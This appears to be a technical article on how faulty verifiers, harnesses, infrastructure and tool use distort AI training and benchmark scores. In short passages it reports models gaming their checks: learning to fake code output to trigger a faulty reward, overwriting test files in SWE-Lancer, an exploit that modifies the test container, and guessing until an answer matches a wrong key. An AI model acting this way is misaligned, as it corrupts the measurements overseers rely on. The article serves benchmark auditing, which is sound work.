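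Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short programming problems. When they reversed every test result in a random 20% of the groups of attempts, the final score fell by less than 1 point. At 30%, it fell by about 2 points. They had only 90 test problems, so the true losses could be larger. When they replaced the tests with the verdicts of a small language model, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704. With a larger language model's verdicts, it was 0.871. The two language models made different numbers and kinds of errors, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

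In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by building specific faults into an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker. Rewarding the word "python" ruined a model. Accepting a random half of all wrong answers did much less harm, and final accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. Rewarding every response that contained "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3%.

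The two words had very different effects because of what the model learned along with them. A response that begins with "Certainly" can still contain correct arithmetic, so training only stalled once nearly every response earned the reward. With "python", the model also learned to write something that looked like code and then make up its output. Another model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault did not harm it.

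Consistent false rejections were usually less harmful because a model can learn to avoid them. When a checker rejected every English answer, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

A low false acceptance rate at the start of training is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against. Once the model learns to trigger the fault, that rate can rise almost to 1. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one with a checker that accepted them only on one side. The one-sided checker had a lower initial error rate but produced a worse model, probably because the model learned to err in that direction. Using a perfect checker on every tenth training step largely fixed the runs that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step.

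## Agent tasks: the test environment as a source of error

An agent's score depends on the test environment as well as the verifier. The agent acts through a harness, in a simulated or live service, on a computer with limited memory and time, and a fault in any of these can change the verdict.

### One booking, four wrong verdicts

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight from Lisbon to Oslo from 3 June to 5 June, choosing the cheapest flight that day. The test has three stages:

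1. The harness loads a simulated airline with a fixed database. It gives the model the request, the airline's rules and a list of tools for searching flights and changing bookings.
2. The model calls a tool, the harness runs the call and returns the result, and this repeats until the model sends a final message or reaches a limit.
3. A program compares the final database with the expected one, which the benchmark's maker produced by carrying out a reference solution.

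This is state-based scoring. The agent can search twice or look up the customer first, because only the final records count. It also can't pass by writing "I have moved your flight" without moving it. But the comparison can still go wrong in four ways:

| What happens | Final database | Verdict | Fair verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fare forbids changes, and the agent does nothing at all | Unchanged, as expected | Pass | Fail, because the customer gets no answer |
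| Two flights are equally cheap, and the agent picks the one that the reference solution didn't | A different flight number | Fail | Pass |
| The agent moves the flight and also cancels the customer's return flight | The moved booking matches | Pass, if the program reads only that booking | Fail |
| The time limit ends the run just before the agent changes the booking | Unchanged | Fail | Unknown |

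The first fault is that τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, can pass an agent that does nothing. Some of its requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found that these requests make up 38% of the airline tasks. An agent that returns empty replies therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent using GPT-4o scores 35%.

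The successor, τ²-bench, had the same fault. *Veritas* audited 146 airline and banking tasks and found that an idle agent received full marks on 23 of them. On another 33, the official verifier failed the idle agent but passed at least one attempt that skipped a step or got a detail wrong. It rejected only about half of such attempts on those tasks.

Valid solutions often fail because the expected result depends on a rule that the verifier's author didn't know or the prompt didn't state. In one τ²-bench task, a silver member books a flight and asks to use her free baggage allowance. A coding agent wrote a verifier for this task without seeing the airline's policy and assumed the allowance was zero, so the verifier rejected a correct booking with one free bag.

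Comparing the whole database would expose the cancelled return flight. But a stricter comparison also rejects more harmless differences, so fixing the third fault can worsen the second. Comparing only totals rejects fewer harmless differences but misses more errors. For example, one verifier in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam checks five totals after a data-processing task and gives full marks even if the agent has assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

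*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that timeouts account for more than half of failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench, and about 68% with some harnesses. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another, but the gap closed when both harnesses had more time. With GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5. A time limit is reasonable because customers care about speed, but a score under a tight limit depends on both speed and ability. A second run with a generous limit would separate the two.

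### A checklist and the errors it found

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on such faults. Its first part covers the task. For example, the harness should clear old data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment at release. The second part covers the verdict. For state-based scoring, the expected states should include every outcome that a successful agent could reach, the comparison should cover records that should not change, and a trivial change shouldn't be enough to pass. The third part covers reporting. Benchmark makers should report statistical uncertainty, simple baselines and the effect of any flaw they can't remove.

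They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers then measured the effect of particular flaws, including some in CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that several of them had helped to build:

| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An idle agent passes impossible requests | 38% for doing nothing |
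| WebArena (using websites) | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions; a model judge accepts empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the test files | 100% possible without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
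| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench (attacking websites) | The verifier looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

These figures measure different things. The 38% for τ-bench is the score an agent can get without doing the tasks, and a capable agent's score may be inflated by less. The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by cheating, whereas the KernelBench figure comes from code that an AI system actually submitted. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had broken, which is also 28%. The tested agent would gain 28 points only if it passed all 13 once they were repaired, so that figure may be an upper limit.

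CVE-Bench was repaired during the study. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers secrets from the delay. The old verifier passed any agent that got the word SLEEP into the database's log, even if the database never paused. Another fault let agents reach a forbidden server directly instead of tricking the website into contacting it. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

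WebArena later gained a checked subset, WebArena Verified. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was also repaired, and Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on it before and after. Some agents moved by up to three places in the ranking, though the overall order barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). The two weakest agents scored lower after the repair. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable helped only agents that could solve hard tasks.

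Newer benchmarks report their own results on the checklist. *MultiVerse* claims to meet 28 of the 33 applicable items, and *Automating ML for Science* names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. Benchmark makers have a reason to grade themselves generously, but outsiders can at least learn from the checklist what to look for.

### Several checks on one attempt

*MultiVerse* simulates 35 services, including email, calendars and payments, and applies up to four checks to each attempt. In the airline example, they would work like this:

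- Code checks required facts in the final database, such as whether the booking is now for 5 June.
- A model judge compares all the agent's database changes with those of the reference solution. It can accept the other equally cheap flight and object to the cancelled return flight.
- A second judge reads the final message to the customer, so an idle agent fails even when the database should stay unchanged.
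- A third judge checks instructions about how to do the work, such as confirming the price before paying.

An attempt must pass every check that applies to it. On tasks with special instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts had the right database and an acceptable reply but broke an instruction, so a database comparison alone would have passed them.

The harness also records why each attempt ended. If a model provider or a container (the isolated environment in which a task runs) fails, the harness marks the attempt for a retry. If the agent uses up its 320 model calls, the attempt counts as a failure.

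Human reviewers agreed with the judges' majority votes in 97.5% of database checks, 92% of final-message checks and 100% of instruction checks. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdict and explanation. The code checks had wrongly rejected an estimated 2.1% of attempts. The researchers found the faulty checks by looking at cases where the code and the database judge disagreed.

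In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), annotators first judged attempts at web tasks on their own, then saw an automatic verifier's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes corrected real oversights, such as missing that an agent had found a list of maps but never given it to the user. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to the verifier.

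That verifier, the Universal Verifier, works on live websites, where the evaluator can't inspect the database. It relies on screenshots and a record of the agent's actions. A model first writes a rubric from the task alone, then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the attempt. This table compares its verdicts on task success, and those of two older verifiers, with human labels. The first figure in each cell is for 140 attempts that the researchers labelled themselves, and the second is for 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators:

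| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, with GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa among the outside annotators was 0.53 to 0.57, about the same as between the verifier and those annotators. The second figures are the better guide because the researchers had tuned the verifier on the first set.

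The low false acceptance rate suits training, but rejecting almost a third of successful attempts is a serious problem in an evaluation. At the second pair of rates, an agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time would score about 45%.

Many of the verifier's early errors came from rubric criteria that a model had invented. One task was to find a live music event on the ticket site Eventbrite and songs by its artists on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information and links to the event and the songs, which the user hadn't requested. If a rubric has two real criteria and three invented ones, all equally weighted, an agent that does everything the user asked can score as little as 40%. The researchers now tell the model to include only what the task requires, and they estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the total gain in agreement.

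They also avoid deducting points twice for the same mistake. One agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, but not for reporting Timberlake's net worth, which it looked up correctly. The verifier scores the agent's conduct separately from whether it completed the task, so an agent that is blocked by a login wall can get full marks for conduct and still fail the task.

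When checks disagree, a verifier should give some evidence more weight. *Veritas* relies on the database wherever it can and uses the conversation only for what the database can't show. In one banking task, a customer gave her date of birth, but the database had no record of an identity check. A verifier without this rule accepted the conversation as proof and passed the attempt, although the official verdict was a fail.

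### The harness as a measuring instrument

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* showed that computing resources alone can change a score by more than the gap between leading models. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model and harness. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the memory recommended for the task. The model scored 6 points higher under the loosest setting, which had no cap.

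The main effect of raising resource limits to three times the recommended level was to prevent crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score didn't clearly change, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but increased the score by almost 4, because the model was now solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

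On one statistics task, some models tried to install many data-science libraries and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch, which needed far less memory. The memory limit therefore determines which approach succeeds. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

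Moving a benchmark to another laboratory can cause larger errors. In the tests for *Veritas*, the official reference solutions for Terminal-Bench 4.0 failed on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on another 10. A model tested in that environment could have failed many of those tasks regardless of its ability.

Changes to outside software can also make a task faulty. Buchanan and colleagues found that 43% of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had problems caused by changes to packages, online services or web pages. Using a frozen copy of a website prevents such problems, but the copy gradually becomes less like the site people use.

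The choice of harness can also favour one model over another. *MultiVerse* compared a simple loop with four harnesses that people use in practice. On average, these four scored almost exactly the same as the loop. But on tasks where the agent had to ask the user questions, the OpenHands harness raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7.

Evaluators should therefore record the harness, its version and the limits with each score. Terminal-Bench uses three-part version numbers that show which old results still count. If the first number changes, as in version 4.0, evaluators must run the agents again. If the second changes, they need only regrade stored attempts, and if the third changes, old scores remain valid. Version 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

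### Five components that are each right 99% of the time

Suppose a test depends on a container, a simulated service, a simulated user, a harness and a verifier, and each works correctly on 99% of tasks. The chance that all five work is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951.

About 4.9% of tasks, or 20 in a set of 400, will have at least one fault. If the agent fails every task that has a fault, an agent that should score 60% will score about 57%.

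The calculation assumes the faults are independent. If all five components failed on the same difficult tasks, only 1% of tasks would be affected, and if their faults never overlapped, 5% would be. The calculation also assumes that any fault spoils the result, but many don't, because the agent can retry or would have failed anyway. A false acceptance can also offset a false rejection.

The 99% figure is too high for some components. According to *MultiVerse*, τ²-bench found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with the simulated user inherited from τ-bench. In *MultiVerse*, reviewers found no violations of the simulated user's guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations. The 99% figure is also per task, not per action. A typical reference solution in *MultiVerse* takes 17 tool calls. If each call worked 99% of the time with no retries, all 17 would work only 84% of the time.

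### Keeping the errors small

This complexity is worth accepting because simpler tests can't measure some important abilities. In *MultiVerse*, some tasks depend on a fact that only the user knows, such as a preferred time for dinner. Agents finished 29.5% of attempts at these tasks without consulting the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user had replied. Questions with fixed answers can't reveal this weakness because the model has nobody to ask. A realistic test with a known error of a few points is more useful here than a precise test of something else, though it can't show which of two models is better when their scores differ by one point.

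Benchmark makers can find many faults before testing any model by checking that the reference solution passes in the environment where the evaluation will run and that an agent that does nothing fails. *Veritas* adds attempts with one step missing, to test whether the verifier is too lenient, and attempts with a harmless extra step, to test whether it is too strict. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* keeps a task only if its reference solution passes and three programs that replay the published example outputs fail. Its verifier agreed with people in 98% of 200 audited cases.

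However, testing a benchmark with an agent that does nothing won't reveal every way to pass without solving the task. *Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The verifiers for these benchmarks ran the tests inside a container that the agent could modify.

An agent's score varies by chance from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature 0 didn't help, since small rounding differences in the hardware can change an early word and lead the agent to take different steps. The standard deviation between runs was often about 1.5 points. At that level, two runs of the same agent will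 differ by 3 points or more about one time in six, while averages of ten runs would almost never differ by that much.

An average or best score can hide unreliable behaviour. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times. On an expenses task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best run, but the Qwen model scored lower in its other runs.

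Published logs let outsiders see whether an attempt ended in a wrong answer, a timeout or a broken service, and whether a pass came from a shortcut. They also make repairs less work. Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents search Terminal-Bench 2.0 for faults using the task files, earlier logs and user reports. When the researchers tested this method against the final list of repairs, with web search turned off, it found 20 of the 28 repaired tasks (71.4%). But it flagged 35 tasks in total, of which only 57.1% were on the list, so maintainers still had to check each report.

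## When an external verifier does part of the solving

In most evaluations, the verifier comes in only after the model has finished. Some systems also run a verifier while the model works, so that it helps to find the answer. Take the 24 puzzle, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, the process might go like this:

1. The model proposes 4 + 7 + 8 + 8.
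2. A program calculates the value, gets 27 and rejects the proposal.
3. The model tries again, perhaps with a message about what went wrong.
4. The model proposes (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The program gets 24 and accepts it, which ends the search.

Only the accepted answer counts toward the score. There are at most 7,680 ways to arrange the numbers, operations and brackets, so a program that tried them all with the same checker would solve every solvable puzzle. A perfect score from such a loop is therefore weak evidence of the model's ability unless the evaluator also reports the number of attempts.

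### LLM-Modulo and its planning puzzles

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed this design for planning problems, where the task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, for example, the actions move blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. A program called VAL checks that each action is possible when the plan reaches it and that the plan achieves the goal.

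Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the system's correctness comes from the verifier. Every plan that VAL accepts works, at least under VAL's description of the problem, however the model arrived at it. The model proposes candidate plans, so it determines how often the system finds a plan at all. Besides accepting or rejecting a plan, the verifier can list one error or every error, or even suggest a repair. The more information it gives the model, the more of the solving it does.

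Without help, GPT-4 solved about 12% of problems on average across several puzzles, and about 34% in Blocksworld. With feedback from the verifier VAL, it solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, a delivery puzzle. In a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and objects, it solved only about 10% even with VAL's feedback. VAL works equally well whatever the names, so the low score must come from the plans GPT-4 proposed.

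The claim in the paper's title, that language models can't plan, is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new problems and no tools. VAL scored the finished plans but took no part in finding them. The problems were also much harder, with up to 477 blocks where the older Blocksworld set had at most five. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program:

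| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle despite the random names, so memory may have helped it there. On the other four kinds, it lost only seven problems in total. The conventional planner still needs far less computation, typically seconds on one processor core.

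Outside help still makes a difference for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests models alone and inside a larger planning system, using four puzzle sets from *PlanBench*, the older benchmark that Kambhampati's group built. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% either way. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than inside the system, where it solved every problem in three of the four sets.

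These results overturn the claim about ability but not the argument about correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans are not guaranteed to work, so a user still needs VAL to know which ones do.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a model has the same probability p of solving a problem on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

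A model that solves each problem on 5% of attempts would solve 99.4% of them (1 − 0.95^100) within 100 independent attempts if a perfect verifier picked out the correct answers.

Now suppose the verifier passes a share a of wrong answers but never rejects a right one. Each attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)a. The search stops at the first acceptance, so the chance that the accepted answer is right is

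p ÷ (p + (1 − p)a).

If p is 0.05 and a is 0.02, this is 0.05 ÷ 0.069, or about 72%. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that the system returns an answer, but they don't make that answer more reliable:

| Attempts allowed | Right, perfect verifier | Right, a = 0.02 | Wrong but accepted, a = 0.02 | Nothing accepted, a = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
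| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 93.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 37.0% | 14.1% | 48.9% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 70.4% | 26.8% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 72.4% | 27.5% | 0.1% |

If the benchmark scores the final answers with the same verifier, the system will score 99.9% after 100 attempts, although only 72.4% of its answers are right. With one attempt, the same verifier overstates the score by 1.9 points. A false acceptance rate that has little effect on an ordinary evaluation can therefore make the score badly misleading when the system is allowed many attempts.

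The ceiling also depends on how often the model is right. With the same verifier, if a model is right half the time, 98% of its accepted answers are right. For the 5% model to reach 95%, the verifier would have to pass fewer than 0.3% of wrong answers. False rejections lower the ceiling too, because they remove right answers and leave the wrong ones. If this verifier also rejected half of all right answers, the 5% model's ceiling would fall from 72% to 57%. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, false rejections only make the search longer, unless the verifier rejects every right answer the model can produce.

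### Why real attempts fall short of the formula

The formulas assume that every problem is equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that it solves half the problems on 10% of attempts and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is still 5%, but with a perfect verifier, 100 attempts solve 50% of the problems instead of 99.4%. With the imperfect verifier, every accepted answer in the unsolvable half is wrong, and after 100 attempts the verifier will have accepted an answer on 87% of those problems. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 72% with one attempt to 45% with 100.

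In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition problems from MATH in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts, but it solved only 61% because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing Llama with Gemma-7B produced a gain of 1.6 points, rather than the 5 expected if the models failed independently, because both tended to fail on the same problems.

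A verifier's errors also repeat. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 passed at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one made almost no difference on that benchmark. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the majority vote added 4.8 points when the model had 64 attempts.

### Weak tests and weak models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made an early measurement of the ceiling. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier that accepted or rejected programs, and much larger sets of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were right. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For some, the share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Using the original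 tests for the final score would have hidden the problem, because the accepted programs had already passed them.

The researchers then gave each right program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even ignoring the cost of computing. The models solved the easy problems early, so later acceptances came mostly from hard problems, where wrong programs were more common. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the share of wrong programs rose more slowly, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

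Iyengar reports that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both findings can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and their wrong programs pass at the two rates above. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs will be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

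Many newer verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, so the system can choose the highest-scoring attempt or set a stricter threshold as the number of attempts increases. The limit then depends on how often the highest scores go to wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that measurements with few attempts can't predict this limit. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated grading and separate criteria improve the choice among attempts at long tasks.

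A strict threshold can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts. Iyengar analysed a coding agent that fixed 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. When a model judge had to approve each fix, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

### When models check their own work

Without an outside verifier, a model has to judge its own attempts. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an early experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. Its results got worse when it criticised and revised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

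Small models still have this problem. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small models answer each mathematics problem four times. When the answers disagreed, a checker could choose one of them or keep the most common answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with always taking the most common answer:

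| Checker | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH-500 | JEEBench (entrance exam problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same small model | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, same instructions | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, free to reason as it likes | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |

The last loss in the first row could be due to chance. On GSM8K, the small models approved right answers only 1.6 times as often as wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that a checker would need a ratio of about 32 for its approval of a single answer to justify overruling three matching ones. The larger model's ratio was 47.5. In one problem, a customer pays $4 for each mowing after the first four. A small model quoted this condition correctly but then approved a solution that charged for every mowing.

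The study doesn't show how well the larger model would have answered the original problems itself, which might have been simpler than choosing among a weaker model's answers. It also can't separate the effect of the checker's strength from that of its independence. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that strength may matter less than it seems. Small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones at checking written proofs, though up to 25% less consistent. With specialised prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

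The best evidence on leading models comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which let six models submit up to 999 answers per task. In one condition, the harness reported whether each submission was correct. In the other, it only acknowledged the submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 and 12.7. Feedback may have made less difference in coding because models could run code there, whereas they had no tools for the exam questions. On three other benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect.

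Even the gains without feedback overstate how well the models check themselves. The researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was right, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't pick out the right one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one on HealthBench, but they kept their correct answers on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback can also inflate scores when the answer key is wrong, because a model whose right answer is rejected can keep guessing until it matches the key.

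A model that checks its own answers can thus miss the errors it made in writing them, though the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this doesn't make every internal check useless.

### Does the score belong to the model?

One view is that a score from a generate-and-check loop measures the whole system and won't carry over to fields without a verifier, such as law. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam supports this view. The opposing view is that using a verifier well is itself a skill, and that the system's score is what matters because people deploy whole systems. Supporters of this view can also point to new mathematics produced by such systems.

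Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, has a model write and revise programs that search for mathematical constructions. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A program can check that no circles overlap, and any valid arrangement proves that the maximum is at least the sum of its radii. The search therefore produces a theorem even if most of the attempts were useless.

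In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much the search method contributes. They gave ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and two much simpler methods $20 each for nine such problems. Asking a model for many separate programs and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of its earlier working programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve's more complex search brought no clear advantage, though it had only one run per problem, so the exact counts could change.

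The researchers then rewrote one problem by hand so that the verifier accepted a wider class of solutions. AlphaEvolve and all three methods had previously lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With the new formulation, all three reached 0.3482, so the human decision about what to search and check mattered far more than the choice of search method.

However, a good verifier isn't enough. Another problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the $20 searches found between 402 and 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, which mattered even though every method could check its arrangements.

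Which view is right depends on what the score is for. An agent's score with a good test suite is relevant to a company that will run it with those tests, but not to someone who wants to know whether the same model can give sound legal advice. Recent progress in planning shows that models can learn to do alone what once required a verifier. But developers can check plans automatically and use them for training, so this progress is much weaker evidence about fields where automatic checking isn't possible.

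### Separating the model's share from the verifier's

Two systems with the same final score can depend on their verifiers to very different degrees. These figures are invented:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Final score, from separate hidden tests | 90% | 90% |
| Score with a single attempt | 82% | 6% |
| Average attempts per task | 1.3 | 240 |
| Average verifier calls per task | 2 | 240 |
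| Score of a weak generator with the same verifier and limits | 15% | 84% |

System A's success comes mostly from its model. System B does almost as well when a much weaker model replaces its own, so its success comes mostly from the verifier and the large number of attempts. The single-attempt score alone wouldn't establish this, because system B's model might be unusually good at learning from feedback. Substituting a weak generator tests that possibility. The generator could be an old model or, for the 24 puzzle, a program that lists every expression.

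Evaluators should count verifier calls separately from attempts because a system may check partial solutions or submit one attempt to several judges. They should also describe the feedback, since a list of errors helps the model much more than a bare rejection. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of computing budgets, which would show whether a system leads from its first attempt or only after many.

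## What a score measures when the model may use tools

When a verifier filters a model's attempts, it does part of the solving. So does a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, whenever the model calls it. Most harnesses score only the final answer, which looks the same whether the model worked it out, had a program calculate it or found it on a web page.

### What each tool takes over

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could predict the output of 427 short programs without running them. They were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of input. The researchers sorted the mistakes in the models' written reasoning into nine types, such as misreading the input, skipping a statement or picking the wrong item from a list. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet misjudged how Python's `split()`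 function divides text.

A model with a code interpreter, a tool that runs code, could run each program and copy the output. It would score close to 100%, and its answers would no longer show any of the nine types of mistake. The score would no longer measure whether the model itself can follow a program.

| Tool | Work it can take over | What a right answer no longer establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Arithmetic | That the model can do the arithmetic |
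| Code interpreter | Long calculations; searches through many cases | That the model can keep track of many steps, or knows why the answer holds |
| Search engine | Recalling facts | That the model knew the answer or could derive it |

Using a tool well is also an ability, because the model has to notice that it needs help, write a correct program or query, and interpret the result. But a single score combines this ability with what the model can do without tools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that web access raised Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 25.4% to 38.6%. Someone who sees only the second figure can't tell how much the model knew without searching.

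### Seven models with and without code

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, November 2025) provides the most detailed comparison. The researchers collected competition mathematics problems and had GPT-5 pick out those where Python code would help but not be enough. Seven models then attempted 1,000 of these problems with and without a code interpreter.

The researchers used four measures:

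- **Final-answer accuracy** is the share of problems with a right answer.
- **Head-to-head comparison** has GPT-5 read the same model's two solutions to a problem, one written with code and one without, and choose the one with fewer errors.
- **Missing steps** is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks.
- **Step score** comes from a smaller model, trained on about 800,000 annotated steps, that judges whether each step is correct.

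The last three apply only to problems that the model got right, because they are meant to measure the reasoning behind right answers. These are the averages for the seven models:

| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Preferred head to head | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Reference steps missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Step score | 76.7% | 71.1% |

Accuracy rose while all three measures of reasoning got worse. With a code interpreter, the models made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic, but nearly all of them made more logical errors, relied on more unjustified assumptions and chose wrong strategies more often. That is plausible, since an interpreter does calculations correctly but doesn't check whether they are the right ones for the problem.

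### When a search stands in for a proof

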